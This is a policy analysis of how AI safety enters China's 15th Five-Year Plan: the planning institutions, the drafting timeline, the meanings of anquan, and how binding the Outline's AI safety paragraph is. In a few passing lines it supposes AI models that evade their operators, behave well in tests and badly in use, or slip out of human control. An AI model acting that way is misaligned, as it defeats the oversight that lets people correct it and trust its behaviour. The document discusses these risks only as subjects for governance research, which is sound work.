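# AI Safety in China's Planning System: From Plan Text to Money, Institutions and Rules

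## China's planning system and what "AI safety" means in it

China's government sets its priorities for the economy, science and society in five-year plans. The current one, the 15th, runs from 2026 to 2030, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the country's legislature, approved it on 12 March 2026. The first plan began in 1953 and followed the Soviet model, using detailed numerical planning to build up heavy industry. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, describes how officials have since loosened the system. By the 2000s they relied less on growth quotas and more on broad policy frameworks, and in 2006 they changed the word for "plan" from *jihua* to *guihua*, which suggests guidance more than instruction.

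A modern five-year plan therefore does little by itself. Ministries, provinces, research funders and companies have to turn the text into budgets, rules and projects, and sometimes they don't. The 14th plan mentioned AI safety once, briefly, and the 15th has provisions on it in several places, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. To judge whether anyone will act on those provisions, a reader needs to know which documents bind whom, who writes them, and what the Chinese word translated as "safety" covers.

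### The ladder of documents

The Communist Party writes the first document. Its Central Committee, a body of some two hundred senior members, met in October 2025 and issued the Recommendations (*jianyi*) for the 15th plan. Some translators call the same text a proposal, as in the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council, China's cabinet, must then organise the drafting of the full plan, the Outline, based on the Recommendations.

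This order of work is old, but it became a legal duty only in March 2026, when the NPC passed the Law on National Development Plans. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the law's three drafts with the final text. Legislators mostly wrote down existing practice, as Xinhua's *Top legislature reviews draft law on national development planning* (2026) acknowledged. One of them, Zhou Guangquan, also argued for the law on the grounds that long-term priorities should not shift easily with the economic cycle or a change of personnel, according to China Policy's *National Development Planning Law*.

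The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, drafts the Outline together with other ministries. The Party leadership and the State Council review the draft, and the NPC votes on it. The Outline has 62 chapters, and EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, runs to about 180 pages. Harris counts 22 boxes in the Outline, which list more than a hundred groups of projects, and finds that it adds detail to the Recommendations but keeps to their main topics. To change the Outline midway, the State Council needs the consent of the Party leadership and then the approval of the NPC's Standing Committee. After publication, NDRC drafts implementing opinions, which every region and ministry must use to work out its own arrangements.

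Special plans come next, each for a single field such as science or energy. They usually add the detail to what the Outline says. China Policy, a research firm, describes ministries' special plans as turning abstract objectives into workable blueprints. Under Article 24 of the planning law, these plans must agree with the Outline on main goals, major projects and the control of risks. If a special plan needs approval from the Central Committee or the State Council, NDRC first checks it against the Outline. An earlier example is the 13th Five-Year Plan for Science and Technology Innovation (2016–2020), one of many listed in the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *China's Science and Technology Innovation Policies* (2026).

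Wording also moves up the planning system. In August 2025 the State Council issued AI+, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, society and government. The Outline came seven months later and, according to *AI Safety in China*, repeats many of the initiative's formulations nearly word for word.

Provinces write their own outlines. In the first three drafts of the law, legislators asked only that local governments follow similar procedures, but the final text requires a province to send its draft to NDRC for alignment, get approval from its own people's congress, and file the approved version with NDRC. Under the same article, localities should also adapt their plans to local conditions and highlight local features, which gives them some freedom in what to emphasize.

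Each March the central government adds a set of annual documents. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* lists the ones a policy analyst reads alongside the plan: the Government Work Report, which the premier delivers, and the planning and budget papers of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Finance. The NDRC's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) is the current planning paper. Article 23 of the law requires the State Council to break the Outline's main indicators into yearly ones. For example, the Outline promises only to keep growth within a reasonable range, and Premier Li Qiang announced the 2026 target of 4.5 to 5 percent in his work report.

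Under Article 27, central funds go first to the major tasks, measures and projects in the Outline, but officials must manage those funds under the budget laws. The Ministry of Finance and the NPC therefore still have to grant the money in a yearly budget. Research funding also requires a project call, in which a funder publishes a guide to the topics it will accept applications on that year, and universities, institutes and companies apply. Once a phrase from the Outline appears in such a guide, a laboratory can be paid to work on that topic.

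### Who does what

Seven bodies recur in the story of AI safety:

- NDRC drafts the Outline and the annual plan, checks other plans against them, and oversees computing infrastructure and data policy.
- The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body dating from 2023, sets the overall direction of science policy.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) does the commission's staff work and coordinates the national research programmes.
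- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main public funder of basic research and chooses projects by peer review.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy for manufacturing, telecommunications and software, AI companies included.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI. It has taken the lead on AI controls and standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).
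- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes standards for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

AI safety is not the main job of any of them. Each comes to it from an older task (growth, research, industry, content control or network security), which affects how it interprets the term.

### Binding and expected targets

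The Outline contains 20 headline numbers. Eight are binding targets, which governments must meet and officials are accountable for. The other twelve are expected targets, which state a hoped-for result without the same accountability. English versions use different words for "expected". EUCLERA uses "anticipatory" in the table of targets and "indicative" in the chapter on implementation.

The central government divides responsibility for meeting a binding target among particular regions and departments. For instance, China must cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 17 percent over the five years and bring the average concentration of fine particles in its cities below 27 micrograms per cubic metre. Officials are supposed to support an expected target by creating favourable conditions, but rely mainly on companies and markets to meet it. One expected target is for national spending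 on research and development to grow by more than 7 percent a year. All three targets under the heading of innovation are expected ones, and none of the plan's 20 targets measures AI safety.

A binding target is strong evidence of priority but weaker evidence of ambition. The target for particles, for example, requires a fall of little more than one microgram from the 2025 level. Harris judges many of the 20 targets loose or easy to reach, citing life expectancy, an expected rather than binding target, which should rise from 79.25 years to 80.

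The planning law sets no penalty for simply missing a target. Article 34 makes progress on the plan an "important reference" in judging how regions and departments perform their duties, and Article 35 provides for punishing officials who abuse their power, neglect their duties or show favouritism in planning work. The pressure to meet targets comes mostly from the Party's scoring of local leaders, which affects their promotion. China Policy is sceptical of the repeated promises to tighten that link, and quotes an old saying that measures from above are met with countermeasures from below.

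### Four meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and faults and "security" for attacks. In official Chinese documents on AI, *anquan* covers four different concerns.

One meaning of *anquan* is political stability and the control of content. The Outline's national security part puts political security first and describes it as the security of state power, the institutional system and ideology. A chatbot that gives forbidden answers about Party history is a failure of *anquan* in this sense. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, argues that the Party's political goals shape official ideas of AI safety so deeply that parts of them are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

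Cyber and data security means defending networks, critical infrastructure, and personal and state data against theft and attack. This was TC260's original area of work.

Another meaning is secure supply, the assurance that foreigners cannot cut China off from something it needs. This explains why the only two targets listed under security in the table of targets, both binding, are for grain and energy production capacity.

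The last meaning, and the one most Western readers expect, covers accidents and, at the extreme, a loss of human control over AI systems. AI Safety in China reported that the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, held a study session on public security in February 2025 that covered AI risks alongside disaster prevention, production safety, and food and drug safety. At a press conference during the 2026 NPC session, the head of MIIT said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, gives more space to catastrophic risks than the first. Frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, belongs mainly in this category, although weapons misuse and major cyberattacks overlap with cybersecurity.

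When a Chinese state testing agency published a list of "safe and reliable" computer processors on 26 December 2023, "safe" largely meant domestic. Every supplier on the list was Chinese, as Fortune (2024) reported, and new rules told government departments to buy only from such a list. The NZ Herald placed the list within a national strategy to replace foreign technology in government and state bodies. An English reader would instead take the phrase to mean free of defects or resistant to hacking. The 15th plan uses a similar phrase, which EUCLERA translates as "secure and trustworthy" information products. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the cybersecurity analyst Mei Danowski translates it as "secure and reliable" and takes the aim to be less dependence on foreign suppliers.

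Translators face the same choice over AI. In the Outline's passage on managing AI risks, EUCLERA translates as "security monitoring" the same words that AI Safety in China translates as "safety monitoring". Both translations are acceptable, but neither makes clear whether the monitors will look for leaked data, banned content or a model that evades its operators. Word counts don't settle the question either. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, compared 14 policy terms and found that "innovation" and "security" were the most frequent in the 15th plan, but many of the mentions of security concern grain, oil and the Party's hold on power. What officials go on to test, fund or forbid is a more reliable guide to what they mean.

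### Three fates of a priority

Once a priority is in a plan, officials can do one of three things with it. They may carry it out as intended. They may absorb it into existing programmes and reshape it to fit their goals. Or they may sideline it, leaving it in official text with nobody responsible, no money, no deadline and no penalty for failure.

Five marks help to tell these apart from outside, and most of them leave a public trace.

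| Mark | Carried out as intended | Absorbed | Sidelined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named body with the stated problem as its task | A body with an older task, which adds this one to it | "Relevant departments", or nobody |
| Budget | Funds or project calls for the stated purpose | Funds from an existing programme, spent by its criteria | None visible |
| Number | A measure of the stated result | A measure the programme already used, such as filings processed | None |
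| Deadline | A date, with progress reports against it | The host programme's dates | "Explore", "gradually", "when conditions are ripe" |
| Consequence | Failure costs the owner money, rank or permission to operate | Failure hurts only where it also harms the host's goals | None |

Suppose a plan includes a line on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. If an institute receives money to run such tests, and a bad result can delay a model's release, officials have carried out the line. If the CAC only adds a few questions to the mostly content-focused assessments it already requires of chatbots, it has absorbed the line. If a second plan repeats the line and nobody has run a test, the line has been sidelined.

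Absorption is the hardest of these to judge because it can help. An existing programme brings staff, legal powers and a budget, which a new office may wait years for. AI safety is a likely candidate for absorption, because AI Safety in China interprets much of the 15th plan's text on AI governance as strengthening existing tools such as algorithm registration and security assessments. The drawback is that the existing programme's purpose usually takes priority when it conflicts with the new one.

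More text about a priority also doesn't prove that officials are carrying it out. The 14th plan called once for the old aim of putting companies at the centre of Chinese innovation, and the 15th devotes a chapter to it. In DigiChina's collection, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, interprets this expansion as a tacit admission that the problem remains unsolved and is getting worse.

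## How a topic gets into a plan

The Outline the NPC approved in March 2026 took more than two years to prepare, and Party leaders had settled its main direction months before deputies voted. Anyone who wants a topic in a plan therefore has to reach the drafters early. The drafters of the 15th plan left a fairly full public record of whom they consulted and when, but it is much harder to learn whose advice they took. AI safety is a good test case because the history of one phrase in the Outline can be traced.

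### The drafting cycle

*The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013) describes planning as a continuous cycle. Officials at every level start reviewing progress in the middle of a plan's third year, and the review continues until it merges with preparation for the next plan. The 15th plan followed this pattern. NDRC held a preliminary study on 17 and 18 December 2023, at the end of the 14th plan's third year, according to Wikipedia's *Fifteenth five-year plan*. In July 2024 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, called for early research on the new plan and an evaluation of the old one, according to the Henan government's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025).

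NDRC also put research questions out to bid. China Policy (2025) counted 74 of them from the commission's planning department, drawn largely from the mid-term evaluation of the 14th plan. Fourteen were on science and technology and another 14 on macroeconomic policy. The department named winning teams for 65 topics and made 70 assignments, because some teams shared a topic. Universities took 29 of the assignments and NDRC's own institutes took 16. About three quarters of the work went to organisations in Beijing. Outside experts therefore contribute at this stage, but they answer questions that NDRC has chosen. China Policy's summary of the topics discusses AI in terms of deployment, which officials should coordinate better with consumption and welfare needs, and does not mention safety.

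The Party's own drafting began in January 2025, when the Politburo put the plan on the agenda of that autumn's Central Committee meeting. Xi (2025), *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, which he delivered when he presented the draft to the committee, is the fullest account of the next nine months. Xi headed the drafting group, with Premier Li Qiang and three other top leaders as deputies. The premier had headed the group for the 11th plan, twenty years earlier. The 2025 group first met on 11 February. Later that month, six research teams went to 12 provinces, and the Central Committee asked Party and state departments to study 35 key topics, which gave ministries a formal chance to argue for their own fields.

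On 30 April Xi held a symposium in Shanghai with provincial leaders. Li Qiang then held three more, for economists, for scientists and technologists, and for grass-roots representatives. Officials invited comments online from 20 May to 20 June (China Daily, 2026). They received more than three million and condensed them into over 1,500 suggestions.

On 4 August the drafters sent a draft to selected Party members, some retired leaders, and the heads of China's other legal parties. They received 452 opinions and made 218 changes. Xi called the process democratic and reported unanimous support, as a leader presenting his own draft probably would. He did not describe the changes or say how many came from online suggestions, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those suggestions reached the text.

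The Central Committee approved the Recommendations at its meeting of 20 to 23 October. Xi told members that the objectives were mainly qualitative and that drafters would work out the necessary numbers for the Outline. Li Qiang chaired a meeting on the Outline the next day. NDRC consulted ministries, local governments, and state-owned and private companies as it drafted the text, according to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Kreab. The Politburo discussed the draft in late February 2026, about two weeks before the NPC's vote, according to a government notice cited in another copy of the *Fifteenth five-year plan* entry. Because the Outline has to build on the Recommendations, a wholly new priority probably had little chance after October, but a ministry could still win a project or a sharper sentence.

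### Four ways in

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment worked backwards from China's finished AI regulations to study how they were made. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he describes a funnel with four layers: real-world events; the views of Xi and the Party; debate among scholars, companies and journalists; and bargaining among ministries. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Xi directed the drafting of the Recommendations, but Sheehan found no sign that he had done so for the regulations, so leaders probably have more influence over a five-year plan than over regulations.

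The most reliable way for a topic to get into a plan is through a leader's speech. In 2018 Xi said that China must make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", which gave policymakers a goal and left the details to them. Officials also cite such speeches directly. MIIT cited a 2019 Politburo study session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, according to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

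Ministries compete to get their topics into plans because a place in a plan brings money and authority. Heilmann and Melton quote Wen Jiabao, then premier, telling a State Council meeting that the government would approve no investment project outside a multi-year programme. The CAC has been the most successful at this on AI. According to Sheehan, it brings its concerns to the Central Committee, drafts rules once the committee approves, and then recruits other ministries to co-sign them. Concern about deepfakes took from 2017 to 2020 to move through the bureaucracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2020 the Central Committee first called for measures on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and by the end of 2022 the CAC had issued rules on both. MOST had similar success with research ethics. Its July 2021 draft became a joint document of the Central Committee and the State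 Council in March 2022. No ministry has taken up severe risks from the most capable models in this way.

Experts take part in planning mostly by invitation. For the 11th plan (2006–2010), NDRC considered ministries' proposals alongside research it had commissioned from Chinese think tanks, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. It also convened a panel of 37 specialists, some favouring state guidance and others markets. Planning officials told Heilmann and Melton that the panel reached a consensus on the plan's core objectives, but these officials were describing their own process. According to the study's timetable, NDRC set up the panel only at the end of October 2005, after the Central Committee had approved the guidelines.

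A few advisers help draft the plans themselves. Xu Ye, of a think tank under MOST, worked on the drafting of several five-year plans and the national AI plan of 2017. According to AI Safety in China (2025), he co-wrote an article in March 2025 warning that people could misuse AI to create bioweapons.

Much plan text is taken from existing policies. In 2003 Shandong province tried out energy-saving contracts with individual companies. The central government put the idea into an energy conservation plan in 2004 and into the 11th Outline in 2006, and a month later it published a programme for the country's thousand largest energy users.

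Industrial policy has a similar history. Chen and Naughton (2016), in *An institutionalized policy-making mechanism*, date China's return to techno-industrial policy, meaning direct intervention to shape particular industries, to 2003. They find that it came in two waves, through a policy process that had become more regular, and they divide that process into four phases. Naughton (2021), in *The Turning Point*, finds the beginnings of the later, full-scale policy in a science programme that the government adopted in 2006. The programme funded sixteen "megaprojects" and started small, but officials increased its funding quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, so even a modest entry in an official document can give them something to build on.

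Wording about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, human-like abilities, seems to have moved up from a city government to the Outline. In 2023 Beijing's municipal government called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*), and the Outline has a nearly identical line. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, found that local AI policies also contained safety measures, including testing, supervision before release, and early warning of risks. It suggested that these might foreshadow national policy.

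### Tracing one phrase

In its passage on AI risk, the Outline commits to safety monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response. Parts of that wording, and the concern behind it, appear in earlier texts.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Xi's speech on AI | "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| July 2024 | Central Committee's Third Plenum decision | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
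| February 2025 | Papers of a new Chinese AI safety association | "early warning thresholds" for potentially catastrophic systems |
| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
| March 2026 | Outline of the 15th plan | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" |

At the Third Plenum in July 2024, where Xi asked for early work on the new plan, the Central Committee adopted a decision that called for the oversight system and better management of generative AI. The call for oversight appeared in a section on public security and public safety. China Media Project (2024) concluded that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. An analyst it interviewed saw the call as the first direct reference in so high a document to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control. The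 committee gave no details, and the ChinaTalk contributor, writing after Xi's speech of April 2025, found that the call had produced nothing of substance beyond the new association.

That speech closed a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, the first on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. In the official summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), most of Xi's remarks were about chips, software, data, industry and talent. But he also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for laws, policies, application rules, ethical guidelines, and systems for monitoring, warning and response. AI Safety in China ranked these safety remarks among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document to date.

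By then the drafting group, headed by Xi, had been working for ten weeks, and five days later he opened the Shanghai symposium. Anyone who worked on the plan after April could draw on his formula. The drafters of the Outline kept it almost intact, but they changed "technology monitoring" to "safety monitoring", which introduces the ambiguous word *anquan*, and attached the phrase to managing risk over AI's whole life cycle.

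Xi does not seem to have treated AI safety as a main issue. When he presented the Recommendations in October, he explained seven key issues and did not mention AI. Officials had meanwhile begun to address AI safety elsewhere. According to AI Safety in China, a standards body published guidelines for AI emergency response before the Outline came out, though they refer to frontier risks only briefly.

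### What the experts asked for

Chinese specialists had asked for much more than they got. Concordia AI reported that by May 2024 some were discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research and "red lines" that AI must never cross. Two groups of scholars had written unofficial drafts of a national AI law. Between them, the drafts included licences for risky models, special oversight of foundation models above a certain size, a new government agency for AI, and a provision on aligning AGI with human values. One group added whistleblower protection to its draft in March 2025.

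Other requests dealt directly with catastrophic risk. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in February 2025 that the government should put existential risks from AI on the national security agenda and set up an institution to coordinate safety work. Xu Ye and his co-authors wanted a list of dual-use technologies and a register of the institutions that work on them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, a statement collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

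The only concrete risks the Outline names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. AI Safety in China reviewed all 30 mentions of AI in it and lists no funding floor, licences or whistleblower protection. The newsletter considers general mechanisms sensible for a document that has to last five years. That reasonably explains why the Outline names so few risks, but it explains the lack of a funding floor less well, because the Outline does set a growth target for total research spending, and a share for safety would have fit beside it.

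The experts also disagreed. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Technical advisers have had more success at lower levels of the system. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new standards roadmap.

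Some requests came too late for the Outline. Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, published a newspaper article around the March 2026 session at which the NPC approved it, calling for an emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills. The special plans that follow the Outline may still take up the idea.

### Advisers or leaders

One explanation for the new wording is that safety-minded advisers persuaded the leadership. They had access to the leadership and used some of the vocabulary first. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was formed in February 2025. It circulated papers proposing early warning thresholds at the Paris AI summit that month, two months before Xi asked for early warning systems.

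The ChinaTalk contributor concluded that the thinking of experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan was resonating with China's top leaders. Xi has written a letter of praise to Yao, a celebrated computer scientist. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua, has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, where "warning" and "response" are everyday terms. The two scientists who have briefed the Politburo on AI had also raised its risks in public. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on security risks from AGI, and Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword.

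The rival explanation is that the leaders had already decided, and much of the evidence for it comes from the same ChinaTalk article. Leaders usually use study sessions to broadcast their settled views. Party staff choose a suitable lecturer and work with him on the text, sometimes for months and with up to three rehearsals. Zheng is not a specialist in large language models, so a campaign by experts on frontier risk does not explain why staff chose him. The timing may owe more to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had caught the leadership's attention by January 2025. Three months of preparation from then would end in April. The Central Committee had also asked for an oversight system nine months before the April session.

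Dating the decision back to July 2024 does not rule out the advisers' influence, because experts may have persuaded leaders before the Third Plenum in conversations that left no public record. Yao had helped convene meetings of Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023 and March 2024, and both ended in joint declarations on risks including loss of control. A month after the plenum, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety had risen among Beijing's priorities, though it was still tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress.

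The Outline's text is a better test of advisers' influence. If they had driven it, it should contain some request of theirs that Xi had not already voiced, but it contains none of the requests described above. Its safety provisions are mostly points from Xi's speech and tools that regulators already use. This fits Sheehan's account, in which experts supply ideas and words and leaders set the direction. Advisers may still have had more influence than that, because they may have asked in private for what the Outline includes.

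Leaders can also change the meaning of an expert's phrase when they adopt it. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good" because reducing AI's dangers benefits every country. In April 2025 Xi called AI itself an "international public good" in a passage about helping Global South countries build up their technology.

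## What the 15th Five-Year Plan commits anyone to do about AI safety

The Outline's main passage on AI safety is one paragraph in Chapter 14, at the end of the part on building a "Digital China". Most of its sentences commit the state to improving existing rules and procedures, and a few promise something new. The paragraph includes no ministry, date or sum of money, so its effect depends mostly on the general rules for carrying out the plan and on what ministries do with it each year.

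### From a clause to a paragraph

The 14th Five-Year Plan had one clause on AI safety, in a section on cybersecurity. CSET translates it as a promise to "accelerate the innovation of AI security technology". It comes between a clause on cybersecurity research and one on making the cybersecurity industry more competitive, so the drafters were probably thinking of security products. The same chapter included plans to explore rules for self-driving vehicles, online healthcare, financial technology and smart delivery, but not for AI in general.

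Five years later the drafters moved the subject to a section on regulation. In EUCLERA's translation, the state will:

- improve AI laws, regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines;
- strengthen the systems for algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment;
- explore rules on who owns what AI produces, and on how developers, operators and users share rights and liabilities;
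- advance risk management over the whole life cycle of AI, and strengthen a framework for monitoring, early warning and emergency response;
- crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches in accordance with the law.

The plan's verbs differ in how much they require. Officials can satisfy "strengthen" by doing more of what they already do. Companies already register algorithms with the CAC and assess the security of chatbots before release, so the regulator could meet that commitment with more filings and stricter checks. "Explore" commits nobody to a result. The promise to manage risk over the whole life cycle could be the most demanding, because taken literally it would require regulators to examine models during training.

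The wording on monitoring, warning and response comes from Xi's April 2025 speech, but the 14th plan's cybersecurity section already listed similar steps for network attacks: threat discovery, monitoring and early warning, and emergency command. Cybersecurity agencies therefore have a system they could extend to AI, and doing so is probably the cheapest way to fulfil the promise. That system would work better for leaked data than for a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use.

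The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which sets the targets for AI+, warns of black-box models (systems whose inner workings people can't inspect), hallucinations and algorithmic bias. The Outline borrows heavily from AI+ but leaves out these three risks, which are faults in AI systems themselves. The risks it names instead are mostly things that people and companies do with AI, which police and regulators can punish under existing law. Neither list includes loss of control or help with building weapons.

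### Research, general AI and the AI+ targets

Outside Chapter 14, the passage closest to technical safety research is in Part Three, in a box of frontier science projects. AI is the first of eight fields listed, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The entry starts with high-performance AI chips and later promises deeper research on "interpretability", the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on data governance and security. Safety researchers want interpretability to find hidden faults or intentions in a model, while hospitals and banks want it to justify decisions. A funder could satisfy the text by paying for either kind of work.

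Part Four contains the phrase about general AI that Section 2 traced to Beijing's municipal government. It encourages innovation in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), robots and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and attaches no safety condition. AI Safety in China calls the phrase deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. It adds that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English. In DigiChina's collection, Johanna Costigan translates the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI and argues that it describes how widely people can use a system, whereas American definitions usually refer to human-like intelligence.

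Two sentences later, the plan promises a comprehensive system for evaluating what models can do. AI+ makes the same promise and says the purpose is to help developers keep improving their models. A national testing system built for that purpose could later add the tests for dangerous abilities associated with Western AI safety institutes, but the promise doesn't require them.

In the AI+ document, the State Council also set the best-known targets in Chinese AI policy, which are more than 70 percent "penetration" for new-generation smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it expects China to have fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society. The document lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables among the devices, but it doesn't define penetration. The rate could be a share of households, of companies or of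 products sold, and one figure covers both phones and agents. An official might reach 70 percent by counting every phone with a built-in assistant, even if nobody's work had changed.

The State Council put NDRC in charge of coordinating AI+ and told regions to adapt it to local conditions. It set no penalty for missing the adoption figures, and it asked for systems that tolerate trial and error in applying AI. Security is the last of its eight supporting measures. The Outline promises to "fully implement" the initiative, but its chapter on AI+ contains no adoption figure.

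Much of the language about *anquan* in the AI+ passages concerns AI as a tool for officials to use in workplace safety inspections, disaster relief, public security and the policing of cyberspace. Caution about AI itself appears where the plan calls for government offices to introduce large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

### Jobs

The planners went into more practical detail about employment than about accidents or misuse. They promised a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on jobs, help for companies to keep workers, retraining for people who have to change jobs, and support for those looking for work. They also want better early warning of large-scale unemployment, and they count on AI to create jobs. The table of main targets includes an urban unemployment rate below 5.5 percent, which is only an expected target but gives officials a reason to care if AI displaces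 workers quickly.

Within about three months, the government turned a general line in the Outline into an instruction in its employment plan. The State Council's plan for 2026–2030 orders the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to Stan (2026) in *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*. Stan calls this a political hedge on the government's own AI build-out. The government writes an employment plan anyway and could add AI to it, which is an advantage that AI safety lacks.

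### National security and defence

The Central Committee's July 2024 call for AI oversight appeared in a section on public security. Part Fourteen of the Outline, on national security, does not name AI. It contains general promises to build security capacity in "emerging fields" and to protect the cybersecurity of new technologies, both of which officials could apply to AI. But the drafters did name biotechnology in the chapter on public safety, promising strict regulation of its research and use.

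The same chapter sets firm duties for workplace safety, but nothing similar applies to AI. Party secretaries and government heads share responsibility for preventing accidents. Inspectors get a list of priority items for each industry, investigators trace responsibility back after an accident, and the central government sends assessment teams to the provinces.

The drafters also took opposite approaches to the timing of regulation. For public safety in general, they want to move towards preventing harm in advance. For new industries, which include robots and other "embodied" AI, they want to explore "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's collection that this means regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. She thinks this approach helped China's internet economy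 grow early on, though she acknowledges that sharp regulatory swings can frighten investors. It suits harms that start small and are easy to see, but it is a poor fit for frontier AI risk because the first serious incident could be very large.

Qi Xiangdong, chair of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, said on 4 March, the day before the NPC session opened, that the security problems of embodied AI were only beginning to appear and would undoubtedly be very serious. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that the draft plan called for refining AI regulations but gave no details.

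The defence chapters, in Part Fifteen, focus on speed. The military is to develop "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them, make more use of data, and build an intelligent military system. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, interprets this as a priority for AI and autonomous systems across the People's Liberation Army. The drafters also promise a better channel for bringing frontier civilian technology into military use. They attach no safety duty to any of this, such as testing before deployment or human control over weapons. Five-year plans contain little about military procedure, so the armed forces may have such rules elsewhere.

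### Who divides the tasks and who checks them

Chapter 62, the last in the Outline, contains the general rules for carrying it out. Every region and department must draw up arrangements that are practical, detailed and "assessable". The government assigns responsibility for public services, the environment and "security safeguards" to particular bodies, as it does for binding targets, but it only provides favourable conditions for industrial development, as it does for expected targets.

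Officials could class the AI safety paragraph as a security task or as part of developing the digital industry, and their choice may matter more than the paragraph's wording. A ministry should receive it as an assignment if it is a security task, but none has to if it is part of industrial development. Its place in the Outline, in a chapter on a healthy environment for digital development, suggests the industrial reading. The table of main targets does too, since none of its indicators, including the two on security, mentions AI. The closest indicator is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent, and the growth of AI companies helps to meet that target.

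Officials will monitor the plan continuously and evaluate it at mid-term, in 2028 if the usual cycle holds, and at the end. The results go first to the Central Committee. The mid-term findings then go to the NPC's Standing Committee and the final report to the full NPC. Auditors and the Party's discipline inspectors oversee major tasks. Where a commitment has no numerical target, a ministry can easily report it as fulfilled by writing that it has strengthened a system, without showing that anyone is safer.

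The planners also promise to write fewer special plans, to avoid "excessive, redundant, and ineffective planning". This makes a separate plan for AI safety less likely.

### Four passages scored

The table scores four passages on the five marks from Section 1. For each mark, a passage gets 2 points if the text states the mark for that passage, 1 if an existing programme or related provision partly supplies it, and 0 if only the rules covering the whole plan apply. The 2030 end date and the two evaluations earn no points because they apply to every promise in the Outline.

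| Passage | Owner | Number | Deadline | Money | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Outline, Chapter 14) | 1: CAC runs existing tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI chips (Outline, Chapter 8) | 1: national research programmes | 0 | 0 | 1: programme funds, no amount | 0 | 2 |
| AI adoption (AI+) | 2: NDRC coordinates | 2: 70 and 90 percent | 2: 2027 and 2030 | 1: fiscal support, no amount | 0 | 7 |
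| R&D spending (Outline, main targets) | 1: State Council sets yearly figures | 2: growth above 7 percent | 2: every year | 1: tax breaks and grants | 1: yearly reporting | 7 |

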